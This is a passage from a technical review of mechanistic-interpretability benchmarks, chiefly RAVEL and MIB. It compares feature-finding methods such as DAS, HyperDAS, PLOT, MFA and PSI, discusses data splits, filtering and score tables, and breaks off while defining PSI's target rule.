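Masking the activations after the city's name may not remove every clue about what the prompt will ask. Some RAVEL prompts begin with a solved example, such as a record that gives the country of Paris, so the activations at the name of the city in question could already reflect the question. Ordinary MDAS does not have this problem because it uses the same subspace and token rule for every question.

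### What HyperDAS gained

The *HyperDAS* experiments compared the method with MDAS at the last entity token in Llama3-8B. They included a symmetric version, trained to treat the base and counterfactual prompts alike when choosing tokens, and an asymmetric one that could treat them differently. These are the Disentangle scores (in percent), with a separate hypernetwork for each entity type:

| Entity type | MDAS | HyperDAS, asymmetric | HyperDAS, symmetric |
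| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City | 66.9 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| Nobel laureate | 74.8 | 75.3 | 73.8 |
| Occupation | 69.4 | 74.8 | 68.1 |
| Physical object | 91.5 | 95.0 | 96.2 |
| Verb | 77.0 | 96.0 | 62.6 |
| Average | 76.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |

The asymmetric version beat MDAS by nearly nine points on average, mainly because of its gains on cities and verbs. It gained almost nothing on Nobel laureates. A single asymmetric hypernetwork trained on all five entity types scored 80.7%.

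These scores can't be compared with the original RAVEL results for MDAS because the language model is different and the dataset's attribute list includes only two of RAVEL's four verb attributes, the past tense and the singular form.

It's not clear how much of the gain comes from finding better tokens. For cities with three tokens, the asymmetric version read the attribute from the last token in at least 95% of counterfactual prompts, but tended to write it to the second-to-last token in the base prompt. If the country is stored in one place, the method should read and write it there. The symmetric version consistently selected the last token for both, and it did slightly better on cities. MDAS also uses the last token, so most of the improvement over MDAS on cities can't come from using a different main token.

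Some of HyperDAS's advantage over MDAS comes from adapting the subspace to each pair of prompts, which MDAS cannot do. Removing the part of the hypernetwork that reads the prompts while encoding the description lowered the score for cities from 82.4% to 76.1%. HyperDAS also changed more than one token in 53% of cases. Its result is therefore closer to a procedure for choosing where to intervene on each pair than to a map showing one location for "country".

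The hypernetwork nearly always read from the entity's name in the counterfactual prompt, but where it wrote in the base prompt changed with depth. It wrote to seemingly random tokens or the start-of-text marker at layer 7, to the entity's name at layer 15, and often to punctuation in JSON prompts at layer 29. The layer 29 positions make some sense, because the model may already have moved the city's attributes to later tokens by then, so changing the name would come too late. But nobody had previously found attributes stored in JSON punctuation. The punctuation may be part of a real pathway, or just a convenient place to insert the new answer.

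HyperDAS doesn't choose the layer. Separate versions were trained at different layers, and the reported results come from the best layer between 10 and 15. For one attribute, a pass through the training data took about 2.4 times as much computation as with MDAS, which is still less than training MDAS separately at three tokens.

### Narrowing the layers with PLOT

On the multiple-choice task, *PLOT*, by three researchers at Cornell, always uses the last token and searches for the right layer. The paper compares this method with a full DAS search that tried ten subspace sizes at each of Gemma's 26 layers for both variables. The full search required 520 training runs and took about eight and a half hours.

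PLOT first measures how a swap changes the output, without training anything. In the earlier coconut example, swapping the position changes the expected answer from "C" to "A", so its effect in the causal model is +1 for A and −1 for C. Swapping the answer token has an effect of +1 for D and −1 for C. For each layer of the language model, PLOT swaps the whole vector and records how much each letter's logit rises or falls.

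It averages these effects separately over the three kinds of counterfactual and rescales them. Each variable and each layer then has a signature of 78 numbers (26 letters for each kind). If swapping a layer has a similar effect to swapping a variable, their signatures should be close.

To match them, PLOT uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for moving a quantity from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. Each of the two variables starts with half of the total. The cost of sending some of it to a layer is the squared distance between the two signatures. If u_i is the signature of variable i, v_j that of layer j, and Π_ij the amount sent from i to j, the main term to minimize is

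Σ Π_ij ‖u_i − v_j‖²

with a second term that keeps the solution smooth.

Standard optimal transport gives every layer the same share, 1/26, which suits this problem poorly because layers that hold neither variable must still be matched with one of them. In all five runs, the standard version selected layer 6 for the position, where swapping the whole vector gave the expected answer in 0% of cases. PLOT therefore uses an "unbalanced" version that allows unequal shares but penalizes them, so irrelevant layers can receive very little. This version selected layer 17 or 19 for the position and layer 24 for the answer token.

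PLOT uses the match only to shortlist layers. For each variable, it takes the six layers with the largest shares, swaps the whole vector at each, and keeps the layer that scores best on a separate set of calibration pairs. DAS then trains only at that layer, which reduces the number of runs from 520 to 20. PLOT doesn't use the test pairs to choose the layer, so the scores avoid the selection problem in RAVEL.

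Here are the accuracies on the test pairs (in percent) and the running times, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Position | Answer token | Average | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAS at every layer | 92.2 | 87.0 | 89.6 | 510 |
| PLOT, then DAS | 88.1 | 86.9 | 87.5 | 25 |
| PLOT with principal components, no DAS | 76.4 | 95.8 | 86.1 | 68 |
| DBM on principal components | 77.0 | 94.4 | 85.7 | 15 |
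| DBM on SAE features | 71.3 | 79.9 | 75.6 | 15 |
| DBM on original coordinates | 78.8 | 66.1 | 72.5 | 14 |

Using PLOT to choose the layer made DAS about 20 times faster and lowered its score by about two points on average. The drop was entirely in the position variable. Scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of two to three points, so even that difference is uncertain. These figures are not comparable with MIB's own, because every test pair here requires the targeted variable to change. The scoring is also stricter, since the model's top token must be the expected letter, whereas MIB accepts a longer output that contains the letter after a space.

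The speedup depends on the baseline. Full DAS was slow partly because it tried ten subspace sizes. With one fixed size for each variable, as in MIB, it would have taken less than an hour at about a minute per run. DBM on principal components took 15 minutes and came within two points of PLOT with DAS.

PLOT can also run without DAS, by repeating the matching within the chosen layer with groups of coordinates or principal components as sites. It then swaps a weighted combination of up to five groups. The weights add up to 1, but PLOT can multiply the whole change by as much as 30. Large factors can push the activations well past their counterfactual values, to states the model might never reach on a real input. Some of these interventions may therefore be closer to steering than to interchange interventions.

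The PLOT paper includes a test where the right sites are known in advance. A small recurrent network learns to add two four-bit binary numbers, reading one pair of bits at a time from the lowest up, so each carry is settled after the corresponding step. In the run reported in detail, PLOT matched all three internal carries to the right steps. Over five runs, DAS guided by PLOT scored 99.1%, the same as running DAS at every step, and took 15 seconds instead of 55. This search was easier than the one in Gemma, though, because there were only four steps to choose from.

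The need for optimal transport is less clear. In one comparison on the multiple-choice task, the researchers replaced it with a direct test of how often swapping each site gave the expected answer. Using groups of original coordinates and no DAS, the direct test scored 85.3% in 24 minutes, compared with 83.3% in 49 minutes for the standard version of PLOT. With a different kind of signature, PLOT reached 86.2% in 41 minutes. A researcher who only needs a layer for DAS could swap the whole vector at each of the 26 layers and compare the results.

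Both shortcuts can overlook a layer where two variables overlap and only a learned subspace would separate them, because a whole-vector swap works best where the targeted variable is alone.

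## Held-out entities, prompts and test sets

A feature may change Paris's continent correctly only because Paris was in the training data. To test for this, a benchmark has to hold out some data from training, and what a good score means depends on which data it holds out. For example, a feature that works in new prompts about Paris may still fail for Vienna.

### New entities or new prompts

Huang and colleagues divide RAVEL in two ways. The Entity split puts half of the entities in the training set and a quarter each in the development and test sets, with the same prompt templates in all three. The Context split divides the templates for each attribute in the same proportions and keeps all the entities in every set. For example:

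| Split | In training | In the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entity | Paris is in the continent of | Vienna is in the continent of |
| Context | Paris is in the continent of | A JSON record for Paris that stops at the continent |

Neither split tests a new city in a new prompt.

The version of RAVEL for Llama2-7B has these sizes:

| Entity type | Entities | Templates | Test pairs, Entity | Test pairs, Context |
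| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City | 800 | 90 | 15,000 | 33,000 |
| Nobel laureate | 600 | 60 | 9,000 | 23,000 |
| Verb | 600 | 40 | 12,000 | 20,000 |
| Physical object | 400 | 40 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Occupation | 400 | 30 | 10,000 | 16,000 |

The test data is less varied than the number of pairs suggests. The Entity test set has only 200 cities, so each one is the base entity in about 75 pairs. In the Context split, the 90 city templates cover six attributes, which leaves about four test templates per attribute, and only about two for occupations. One awkward template can therefore change a score noticeably.

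### The 2024 results on both splits

Huang and colleagues published these Disentangle scores (in percent) in 2024. They are for Llama2-7B, which is now an old model:

| Method | New entities (Entity) | New prompts (Context) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| RLAP | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DBM | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| MDBM | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
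| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The methods rank in almost the same order on both splits. Only RLAP, which learns from attribute labels, and DBM, which learns from expected outputs, change places. DBM leads by 3.4 points on new entities and trails by 1.1 on new prompts. Much of the change comes from occupations, where DBM drops from 48.3% to 41.7% and RLAP rises from 46.9% to 49.1%. Each score comes from a single run, so the 1.1-point gap may be noise.

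The split has a larger effect on the gaps between methods. MDAS, which is also trained to leave the other attributes unchanged, beats DAS by 3.6 points on new entities and by 8.3 on new prompts.

The ranking of methods is also less stable within a single entity type. For Nobel laureates, DAS is about level with RLAP on new people (55.5% against 55.8%) but almost 14 points behind on new prompts (46.5% against 60.1%). DAS ranks second on average, but not on either split for laureates.

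It's tempting to conclude from the MDAS scores that new prompts are easier than new entities. For cities, however, all seven methods that learn something did worse on new prompts. The Cause scores of MDAS show how much this depends on the attribute:

| Targeted attribute | New entities | New prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country of a city | 65.6 | 70.7 |
| Language of a city | 51.7 | 20.0 |
| Country of birth of a laureate | 28.0 | 72.8 |
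| Color of an object | 19.8 | 61.5 |
| Past tense of a verb | 1.2 | 17.3 |

Language is the exception, with a Cause score that fell on new prompts for all seven methods, by 18 to 20 points for DAS, DBM and MDBM. The most likely reason is that the few test templates for language happened to be hard.

The feature MDAS finds works far better on entities from the training data for a laureate's country of birth and an object's color. The Iso scores differ by less than four points between the splits, so the higher Cause scores don't come from disturbing everything more. MDAS seems to have learned something about these people and objects that carries over poorly to others.

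### How a familiar entity can help

On the Context split, the linear probes that Huang and colleagues trained at layer 7 were at least 99% accurate for all 23 attributes. On the Entity split, they still predicted a city's continent well, but they were only 18% accurate for its latitude, 1% for a laureate's birth year and 0% for a verb's past tense.

Linear algebra explains the near-perfect scores. An activation vector in Llama2-7B has 4,096 coordinates, and there are only 800 cities. If the cities' vectors are linearly independent, a linear classifier can fit any labels, even random ones. In the Context split every test city is also a training city, so the classifier only has to identify the city to give the right label. A city's vector varies somewhat from prompt to prompt, but evidently not enough to lower the scores much. So a perfect score on new prompts doesn't show that the model represents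 latitude.

The 0% for the past tense is not very informative either. Every verb has its own past tense, so the right answer for a new verb is not among the classes the probe learned. An interchange intervention doesn't have this limitation, because it copies a value without classifying it. DAS changed the past tense of new verbs correctly in 92% of tests, although it changed nearly everything else too.

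Memorization may also explain why features from the early layers failed on new cities. In those layers, the vector at the end of a city's name probably represents mostly the name, because the model hasn't yet retrieved the country. Intervening on a subspace trained there can still change the answer, because it swaps enough of the name that later layers look up a different city. But training only has to find directions that distinguish the training cities, and new cities may differ along others. The Context split can't reveal this problem, because a feature that works only for the training cities would pass.

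The same thing may have happened with the laureates and objects. Huang and colleagues used layer 16 for cities but layer 7 for all the other entity types. If the model retrieves a laureate's country of birth only after layer 7, a feature at that layer could affect the model's answer only through the person's name.

### MIB's four sets

MIB has a training set for finding features, a validation set for tuning, a public test set for quick trials, and a private test set that only the leaderboard uses. Mueller and colleagues give these sizes:

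| Task | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| MCQA | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| ARC (Easy) | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| ARC (Challenge) | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 |
| City attributes (RAVEL) | 100,000 | 16,000 | 1,000 | – |

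They list a single test set for the city attributes. The causal-variable baselines don't cover subtraction or the Challenge questions.

The indirect object identification task (IOI) has the strictest split. According to the main text, the private test set contains names and objects that appear in neither the public training set nor the public test set. According to the appendix, the separation is wider, and each of the four sets has its own templates, names, objects and places. A feature trained on sentences about Nick and John therefore has to work for other names in differently worded sentences, a combination that RAVEL never tests. If the appendix is right, the public test set is as unfamiliar as the private one, and the main advantage of the private set is that nobody can tune a method on it.

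The groups are small, though. Mueller and colleagues wrote the sentences using 43 templates and 166 first names. If these are totals, each set has only about 11 templates and 40 names, even though it contains thousands of sentences.

New addition problems are a weaker test of the carry. The carry depends only on the two units digits, which have 100 possible combinations, so each should appear about 340 times in the 34,400 training prompts. A test sum like 37 + 85 may be new, but the training set will contain many other sums with a 7 and a 5 in the units. In principle, a feature could pass the test by memorizing which combinations produce a carry. A stricter split would keep some combinations out of training.

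For cities, MIB reports one score per variable and doesn't separate new entities from new prompts. If a country feature gets a low score, we can't tell which of the two caused it.

### Training on about a hundred questions

MCQA has by far the smallest training set. Its 110 questions give about 300 pairs, so training the baselines for eight epochs in batches of 64 took only about 40 updates. PCA did very badly on this task, and Mueller and colleagues suspect there was too little data to compute good components.

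ARC provides a useful comparison because it has the same two variables and about 20 times as many training questions. Here are the scores for learned masks on the original coordinates and on principal components, averaged over layers (in percent):

| Variable and model | MCQA, original | MCQA, PCA | ARC, original | ARC, PCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer token, Gemma | 84 | 57 | 82 | 78 |
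| Answer token, Llama | 86 | 65 | 85 | 84 |
| Position, Gemma | 63 | 52 | 63 | 64 |
| Position, Llama | 66 | 53 | 69 | 72 |

PCA is 11 to 27 points worse than the original coordinates on MCQA. On ARC it is at most 4 points worse, and it is slightly better for the position.

We should expect this because n vectors, after subtracting their mean, can vary along at most n − 1 directions. The activations from 110 prompts give at most 109 useful components, while Gemma's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. Adding all three counterfactual versions of each question would raise the limit only to 439. If part of the answer token lies outside these directions, no choice of components can swap that part.

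The full-vector baseline supports this explanation. If the set of components were complete, a mask could select all of them and reproduce the full-vector swap. But for the answer token in MCQA, PCA scores lower on average than the full vector in all three models (57% against 61% in Gemma, 65% against 77% in Llama, and 22% against 35% in Qwen). A poorly trained mask could also cause this gap.

ARC questions are also much more varied than questions about colors, which may help PCA regardless of how many there are. Training on just 110 ARC questions would separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

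Having little data doesn't hurt every method. For the answer token in Gemma, DAS learns roughly 2.7 million numbers from the same 300 or so pairs and still averages 95%. PCA can use only the directions along which its examples vary, whereas DAS can adjust its subspace based on the effect on the output.

### Leaving out questions the model gets wrong

Both suites test only examples that the language model mostly or always answers correctly. Suppose a model wrongly answers that a small Slovak town is in Poland. If we swap the town's country into a prompt about Paris, a perfect feature will make the model answer "Poland". The expected output is "Slovakia", so without this restriction the benchmark would count the answer as a failure of the feature, although the mistake was already in the model. Huang and colleagues also restricted the examples because methods might be biased in different ways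 on wrong answers.

The two suites filter differently. RAVEL keeps the entities with the highest accuracy across all templates and the templates with the highest accuracy across all entities. For some attributes it accepts approximate answers, such as a latitude within two degrees of the right one. A few wrong answers remain, but every entity still appears with every template. MIB instead drops individual pairs if the model gets either prompt wrong. (For training the filter seems to matter little, since Muratore and Mathis lost less than a point on MCQA without it.)

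Most of the 800 cities that RAVEL keeps are presumably well known. The Entity split therefore tests a method on new cities, but the language model probably has about as much information about them as about the training cities. A feature that works for these cities might not work for an obscure town about which the model has only vague information. Mueller and colleagues suggest that MIB could be extended to cover explanations of the model's failures.

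The filter is fair for comparing methods within one language model, because every method is tested on the same pairs, but scores for different models are based on different examples. For the MCQA pairs that change only the letters, the filter leaves 26 usable public test questions for Qwen and 35 for Gemma. The published accuracies imply between 41 and 45 for Llama. Each question accounts for almost four points of Qwen's score on these pairs.

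ARC is larger, but the filter also removes more of it. If a model answers a share p of the base prompts and a share q of the counterfactual prompts correctly, the share of usable pairs must lie between p + q − 1 and the smaller of p and q. That gives these ranges:

| What changes in the counterfactual | Usable with Gemma | Usable with Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position only | 57–78% | 86–93% |
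| Letters only | 36–57% | 79–86% |
| Both | 34–55% | 78–85% |

So Gemma's test leaves out about half of the questions with new letters, probably including many of the harder ones, while Llama is tested on most of them. If the two models get the same score, Llama's may be more impressive.

For addition, the filter could change the balance of the test. Suppose Gemma's 65% accuracy on sums comes from getting about 80% right when there is no carry and 47% right when there is one. Then only about a third of the remaining sums would have a carry, and the share of random pairs with different carries would fall from 50% to 44%. An intervention that does nothing would therefore score a few points higher.

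A fairer comparison of models would use only the examples that all of them answer correctly.

### Generalization that the splits don't test

RAVEL and MIB hold out examples of an attribute or variable but never a whole attribute. This matters most for methods like MDAS, which is trained to preserve the same attributes that its Iso score measures. Swapping a city's continent might still change the model's answers about attributes outside that set, such as the city's population or currency. One could leave time zone out of training and then test whether the swap changes the model's answers about it.

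The splits don't hold out attribute values either. Most countries in RAVEL's Entity test probably also have cities in the training set. Holding every French city out of training would test whether a country feature can transfer a country absent from training.

The splits also don't test whether a feature carries over to another task. MCQA and ARC share a causal model, so a subspace for the position of the correct option in color questions should also work for science questions, but MIB trains and tests the baselines separately on each task. Mueller and colleagues also prepared versions of MCQA with two to ten options, but they report results only for questions with four, so we don't learn whether the feature could point to a fifth option.

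Even a change of answer labels can affect the result. Muratore and Mathis trained position subspaces on capital letters in Gemma, then tested them with other labels without retraining. With lowercase letters in both prompts, the swap worked every time. With digits only in the counterfactual prompt, it worked in 92% to 96% of cases. With digits only in the base prompt, it worked in 45% to 49%, even though Gemma answers 95% of digit-labeled questions correctly. Results were similar for DAS and their own method. The subspace apparently holds the position whatever the labels are, but the model doesn't rely on it alone when the answer is a digit. MIB's causal-variable track doesn't use digit labels, so a feature can get a perfect score there and still miss part of how the model answers multiple-choice questions.

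A learned feature also applies only to the language model it was learned on. Directions learned in Gemma have no direct meaning in Llama, whose activation vectors have a different length, so at most the ranking of methods can carry over. MIB partly checks whether it does by repeating most tasks on two or three models. The RAVEL results come from Llama2-7B alone, and Huang and colleagues advise anyone choosing a method for another model to rebuild the benchmark for that model first.

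## Which methods come out ahead

In MIB's published results, distributed alignment search (DAS) has the best average for almost every variable, and learned masks on the original coordinates usually come second. Several newer methods have since scored higher than DAS on some tasks. But their developers used different data splits and training budgets, so part of each gain may come from those differences.

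### The baseline results

The table gives each baseline's interchange intervention accuracy in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer's accuracy in parentheses. The DBM, PCA and SAE columns are for learned masks over the original coordinates, principal components and SAE features, respectively.

| Task and variable | Model | DAS | DBM | PCA | SAE | Full vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
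| MCQA, answer token | Gemma | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| | Llama | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| | Qwen | 86 (95) | 46 (94) | 22 (76) | – | 35 (99) |
| MCQA, position | Gemma | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| | Llama | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| | Qwen | 78 (100) | 60 (99) | 54 (100) | – | 49 (99) |
| ARC (Easy), answer token | Gemma | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 78 (98) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) |
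| | Llama | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| ARC (Easy), position | Gemma | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| | Llama | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Addition, carry | Gemma | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| | Llama | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| City, continent | Gemma | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
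| | Llama | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| City, country | Gemma | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| | Llama | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| City, language | Gemma | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 50 (56) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |
| | Llama | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

MIB scores the indirect-object task by squared error. DBM (2.22 for the subject's position and 2.35 for the name) and PCA (2.24 and 2.33) score between DAS and the full vector. There is no SAE result for this task.

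Mueller and colleagues conclude that DAS generally performs best and that masks over the original coordinates or principal components perform well. They also conclude that SAE features are no better than the original coordinates.

DAS has the highest mean in 17 of the 18 rows and beats DBM by 9.6 points on average. That average includes a 40-point gap for the answer token in Qwen, but the median gap is still 7.5. At the best layer, the average lead shrinks to 4 points, and DAS has the sole top score in 11 rows, ties for it in two and loses in five. Four of those five losses are for the answer token, where copying the whole vector at the right layer works 99% or 100% of the time.

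It would be surprising if DAS did not lead, because it is the only baseline that learns its directions from the expected outputs.

DBM also has a higher mean on the original coordinates than on SAE features in all 16 rows that include both. The average gap is about 10 points on multiple-choice questions but only 3 on city attributes. At the best layer, SAE features lead in three rows, by one point each. PCA has a lower mean than DBM in 16 of 18 rows. The exceptions are the two ARC rows for position, where PCA leads by 1 and 3 points.

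### Results that break the pattern

DAS has the highest mean in every row except the carry in Gemma, where it comes second to last. That ranking is weak evidence about DAS, since all five methods average within a few points of 25%, the score of an intervention that has no effect.

Copying the whole vector at the best layer gives the expected answer for the position variable 99% of the time in Qwen, compared with 77% in Gemma and 68% in Llama. At some site, Qwen apparently represents the position before it has retrieved the letter, so a method doesn't need to separate the two. All four methods tested on position in Qwen score 99% or 100%, so the best-layer scores can't rank them.

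SAE features can do worse than the full vector with no featurizer. For the position variable, their best-layer score is 3 to 12 points below the full vector's in all four rows with an SAE result. Even swapping every SAE feature doesn't exactly reproduce swapping the whole vector. SAEs do very well on other variables, such as the answer token in Llama on MCQA, where they score 99% at the best layer. Mueller and colleagues describe them as "high-variance" for this reason.

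### Published versions that disagree

The numbers in the table come from the latest version of the MIB paper, the version that Muratore and Mathis say they could reproduce from the released code. According to them, it differs from the version that Mueller and colleagues published at ICML 2025 only in the arithmetic column, so two papers may correctly quote different MIB scores for the carry.

Other columns have changed too. An earlier version has the same results for ARC and addition as the latest one, but different results for MCQA, city attributes and indirect objects. Here are some of the larger or more consequential changes (means over layers, in percent, except for the last two rows):

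| Result | Earlier version | Latest version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MCQA position, Llama: DBM | 57 | 66 |
| MCQA position, Llama: PCA | 65 | 53 |
| Continent, Gemma: DBM | 63 | 66 |
| Continent, Gemma: SAE | 64 | 64 |
| Continent, Llama: DAS | 69 | 75 |
| Country, Llama: DAS | 54 | 58 |
| Subject's position: DAS (error) | 1.93 | 2.20 |
| Subject's name: DAS (error) | 2.19 | 2.08 |

DAS leads in both versions, but the order of the other methods is less stable. For the position variable in Llama, PCA beats DBM by 8 points in the earlier version and trails it by 13 in the latest. On the project's website, Mueller and colleagues name the continent variable in Gemma as the one exception to their conclusion about SAEs. The exception held for the earlier means, where SAE features led by a point, but in the latest version they trail by two.

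Another problem is that the indirect-object scores for DAS have been only partly reproduced. When Muratore and Mathis ran DAS with the benchmark's evaluator, they got an error of 2.27 for the subject's position, close to the published 2.20. For the name they got 2.93 instead of 2.08, which is slightly worse than swapping the whole output of the same head. A new method with an error of 2.5 for the name would therefore beat DAS only if it were compared with the reproduced score.

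### How to submit a method

A team that enters MIB's causal-variable track uploads a trained method, and the benchmark runs the interventions. Arad and colleagues list what each entry must contain for a given variable:

- a trained featurizer, which maps the activation to new coordinates
- its inverse, which maps them back
- the indices of the coordinates that hold the variable

If the featurizer isn't a type the baselines use, the team also has to upload Python code that loads it. Another script can pick the token position separately for each prompt, which is useful in MCQA, for instance, because the position of the correct option's letter depends on the length of the question. An entry can have a different featurizer and set of coordinates at every layer.

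Participants upload the files to a repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The leaderboard then queues the entry for evaluation on the private test set. Participants therefore can't use private scores to choose which of several runs to submit.

The upload contains only the result of training, so readers can't tell from the score whether a team used ten times as many updates as MIB's baselines or generated extra prompts. A high rank on the leaderboard is therefore evidence that a particular set of features works well, but weaker evidence that the method would win with equal resources.

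### The 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP workshop used this procedure for its 2025 competition. The only team in the causal-variable track, Lea Hirlimann and eight colleagues, submitted two variants of DAS.

The first, called "nonlinear", adds a small neural network to the step in which DAS mixes the base and counterfactual features. If x is the input to this step, the network computes

u = GeLU(W₁x)

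x̂ = tanh(W₂u)

GeLU and tanh are standard nonlinear functions, and W₁ and W₂ are matrices learned during training. According to Arad and colleagues, the network is active only during training. The second variant, "orthogonal", omits the network and applies only tanh to the features.

These are the scores next to MIB's published DAS results, again as the mean over layers with the best layer in parentheses:

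| Variable and model | DAS | Orthogonal | Nonlinear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continent, Llama | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country, Llama | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language, Llama | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Carry, Llama | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |
| MCQA answer token, Llama | 94 (100) | – | 95 (100) |
| MCQA position, Llama | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |
| MCQA answer token, Qwen | 86 (95) | 90 (98) | 89 (98) |
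| MCQA position, Qwen | 78 (100) | 78 (100) | 81 (100) |

The gains on city attributes are large. For the country, an intervention that does nothing scores about 50%. DAS closes 16% of the gap between that and a perfect score, and both variants close 40%. Outside the city attributes, the gains are between 0 and 4 points, except that the orthogonal variant scores a point below DAS for the carry. Arad and colleagues nevertheless describe the gains as significant "across tasks and models".

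The extra network doesn't seem to matter much. The two variants differ by at most one point in the five rows with results for both, except on Qwen's position variable, where the nonlinear one leads by three. The improvement on the city attributes probably comes from something both variants share, such as the tanh or the way the team trained them.

Neither variant has results for Gemma, ARC or the indirect-object task. The orthogonal variant covers 6 of the 18 rows in MIB's accuracy table and the nonlinear one covers 7, so an overall average for either would mostly reflect which rows the team filled in. It is also unclear whether the nonlinear steps find something the language model itself uses.

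### MFA, which looks for regions

DAS, PCA and SAEs all describe an activation by directions that are the same everywhere in the space. *From Directions to Regions*, presented at ICML 2026, instead divides the space into regions and gives each region its own directions. The method is a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s. It describes an activation h as

h = μ_k + W_k z + ε

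where μ_k is the center of region k, the columns of W_k are a small number of directions along which activations in that region vary, z holds the coordinates along them, and ε is noise. A region might contain activations about film genres, for example, with directions inside it that separate detective stories from fantasy.

Training adjusts the centers, directions and noise to make the observed activations as probable as possible. It needs no labels. To use the model as a featurizer, one finds the most probable region for an activation and then computes its coordinates there:

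z = (I + W_kᵀΨ⁻¹W_k)⁻¹ W_kᵀΨ⁻¹(h − μ_k)

Here Ψ is the covariance matrix of the noise. A learned mask then selects which parts to swap, as it does for SAE features in MIB. It can select the region, some of the coordinates inside it, or both. The mask is trained on expected outputs, so only the featurizer is unsupervised.

The paper reports these best-layer scores (in percent):

| Variable and model | PCA | SAE | DBM | MFA | DAS |
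| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continent, Gemma | 70.0 | 71.7 | 69.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Country, Gemma | 53.0 | 56.1 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Language, Gemma | 56.0 | 58.9 | 58.0 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| MCQA position, Gemma | 77.9 | 64.9 | 82.1 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Continent, Llama | 74.0 | 70.6 | 78.1 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Country, Llama | 54.0 | 57.6 | 60.4 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Language, Llama | 57.0 | 56.8 | 63.1 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
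| MCQA position, Llama | 74.3 | 65.6 | 75.0 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

MFA beats the SAE in every row, and on continents it is slightly ahead of DAS. On MCQA it is far behind DAS.

The protocol favors MFA somewhat. MFA's developers scored it on MIB's validation split but took the other methods' scores from MIB. For each task, they also trained MFAs with two different numbers of regions and two different numbers of directions, then reported the best combination. The copied scores differ from the latest published ones by up to three points. For example, PCA's MCQA score in Gemma was copied as 77.9%, but the latest figure is 81%. With about 1,000 test examples for city attributes, a DAS score of 84% has a standard error of over a point, so MFA's 1.5-point lead for the continent in Gemma is too small to show that MFA is better.

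The comparison with SAEs also mixes a difference in method with a difference in training data. For this test, the researchers trained the MFAs on MIB's own training prompts, whereas the SAEs were trained on general text. A fair test of regions against global directions would require training both methods on the same activations.

Two experiments in the paper help explain MFA's results. In the first, the mask could select only regions and not the coordinates inside them. The scores for cities in Gemma hardly changed (86%, 59% and 64% for continent, country and language), but the MCQA score fell from 80% to 39%. The second used a single factor analyzer, which amounts to one region for the whole space. It matched MFA on cities but scored 35% on MCQA, barely above the 33% for doing nothing.

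The city attributes don't require separate regions. A single factor analyzer, though closely related to PCA, did much better on cities than MIB's PCA baseline. Perhaps a mask over 10 or 20 coordinates is easier to learn than one over thousands, or perhaps modeling the noise helps. The regions clearly matter on MCQA, but MFA does worst there compared with DAS.

The results also depend on whether scores are averaged across layers or taken from the best layer. In the layer-by-layer scores in the paper's appendix, MFA and the SAE both average 51% for the MCQA position in Gemma, while DBM averages 63%. MFA reaches 80% at layer 17 but doesn't exceed 69% at any other layer. Its averages are better on cities, where it gets 78% for the continent in Gemma, compared with 75% for DAS.

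Oddly, MFA stays at 82% for the continent in the last nine layers of Llama, while the SAE falls to about 62%, roughly the score with no intervention. By the last layer, changing the city's token comes too late to have much effect. The last token of the counterfactual prompt shouldn't hold the continent either, because whenever the base prompt asks for the continent, the counterfactual prompt asks for something else or is a Wikipedia sentence. MFA may be deriving the continent from other information at that token, such as the city's language. Someone should check this before concluding that Llama stores the continent there.

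### PSI, which learns from the model's own answers

Muratore and Mathis's method, Programmable Semantic Interventions (PSI), takes its training targets from the language model's own answers. It performs the same swap as DAS but needs no causal model. The researcher writes a list of the answers that the variable can lead to and a rule for how the answer should change after a swap. Muratore and Mathis call this combination a semantic program.

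For the position variable, the list is the prompt's option letters in order. PSI measures how the language model divides its probability among them. If the model puts 70% on the second letter and 5% on each of the other three, the four letters hold 85% of the probability, and dividing each probability by that total gives (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06). This list of shares is called the reading.

The target after the swap is q(c), the reading for the counterfactual prompt, applied to the base prompt's letters.

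City attributes need a rule with a condition:

target = γ q(c) + (1 − γ) q(b)

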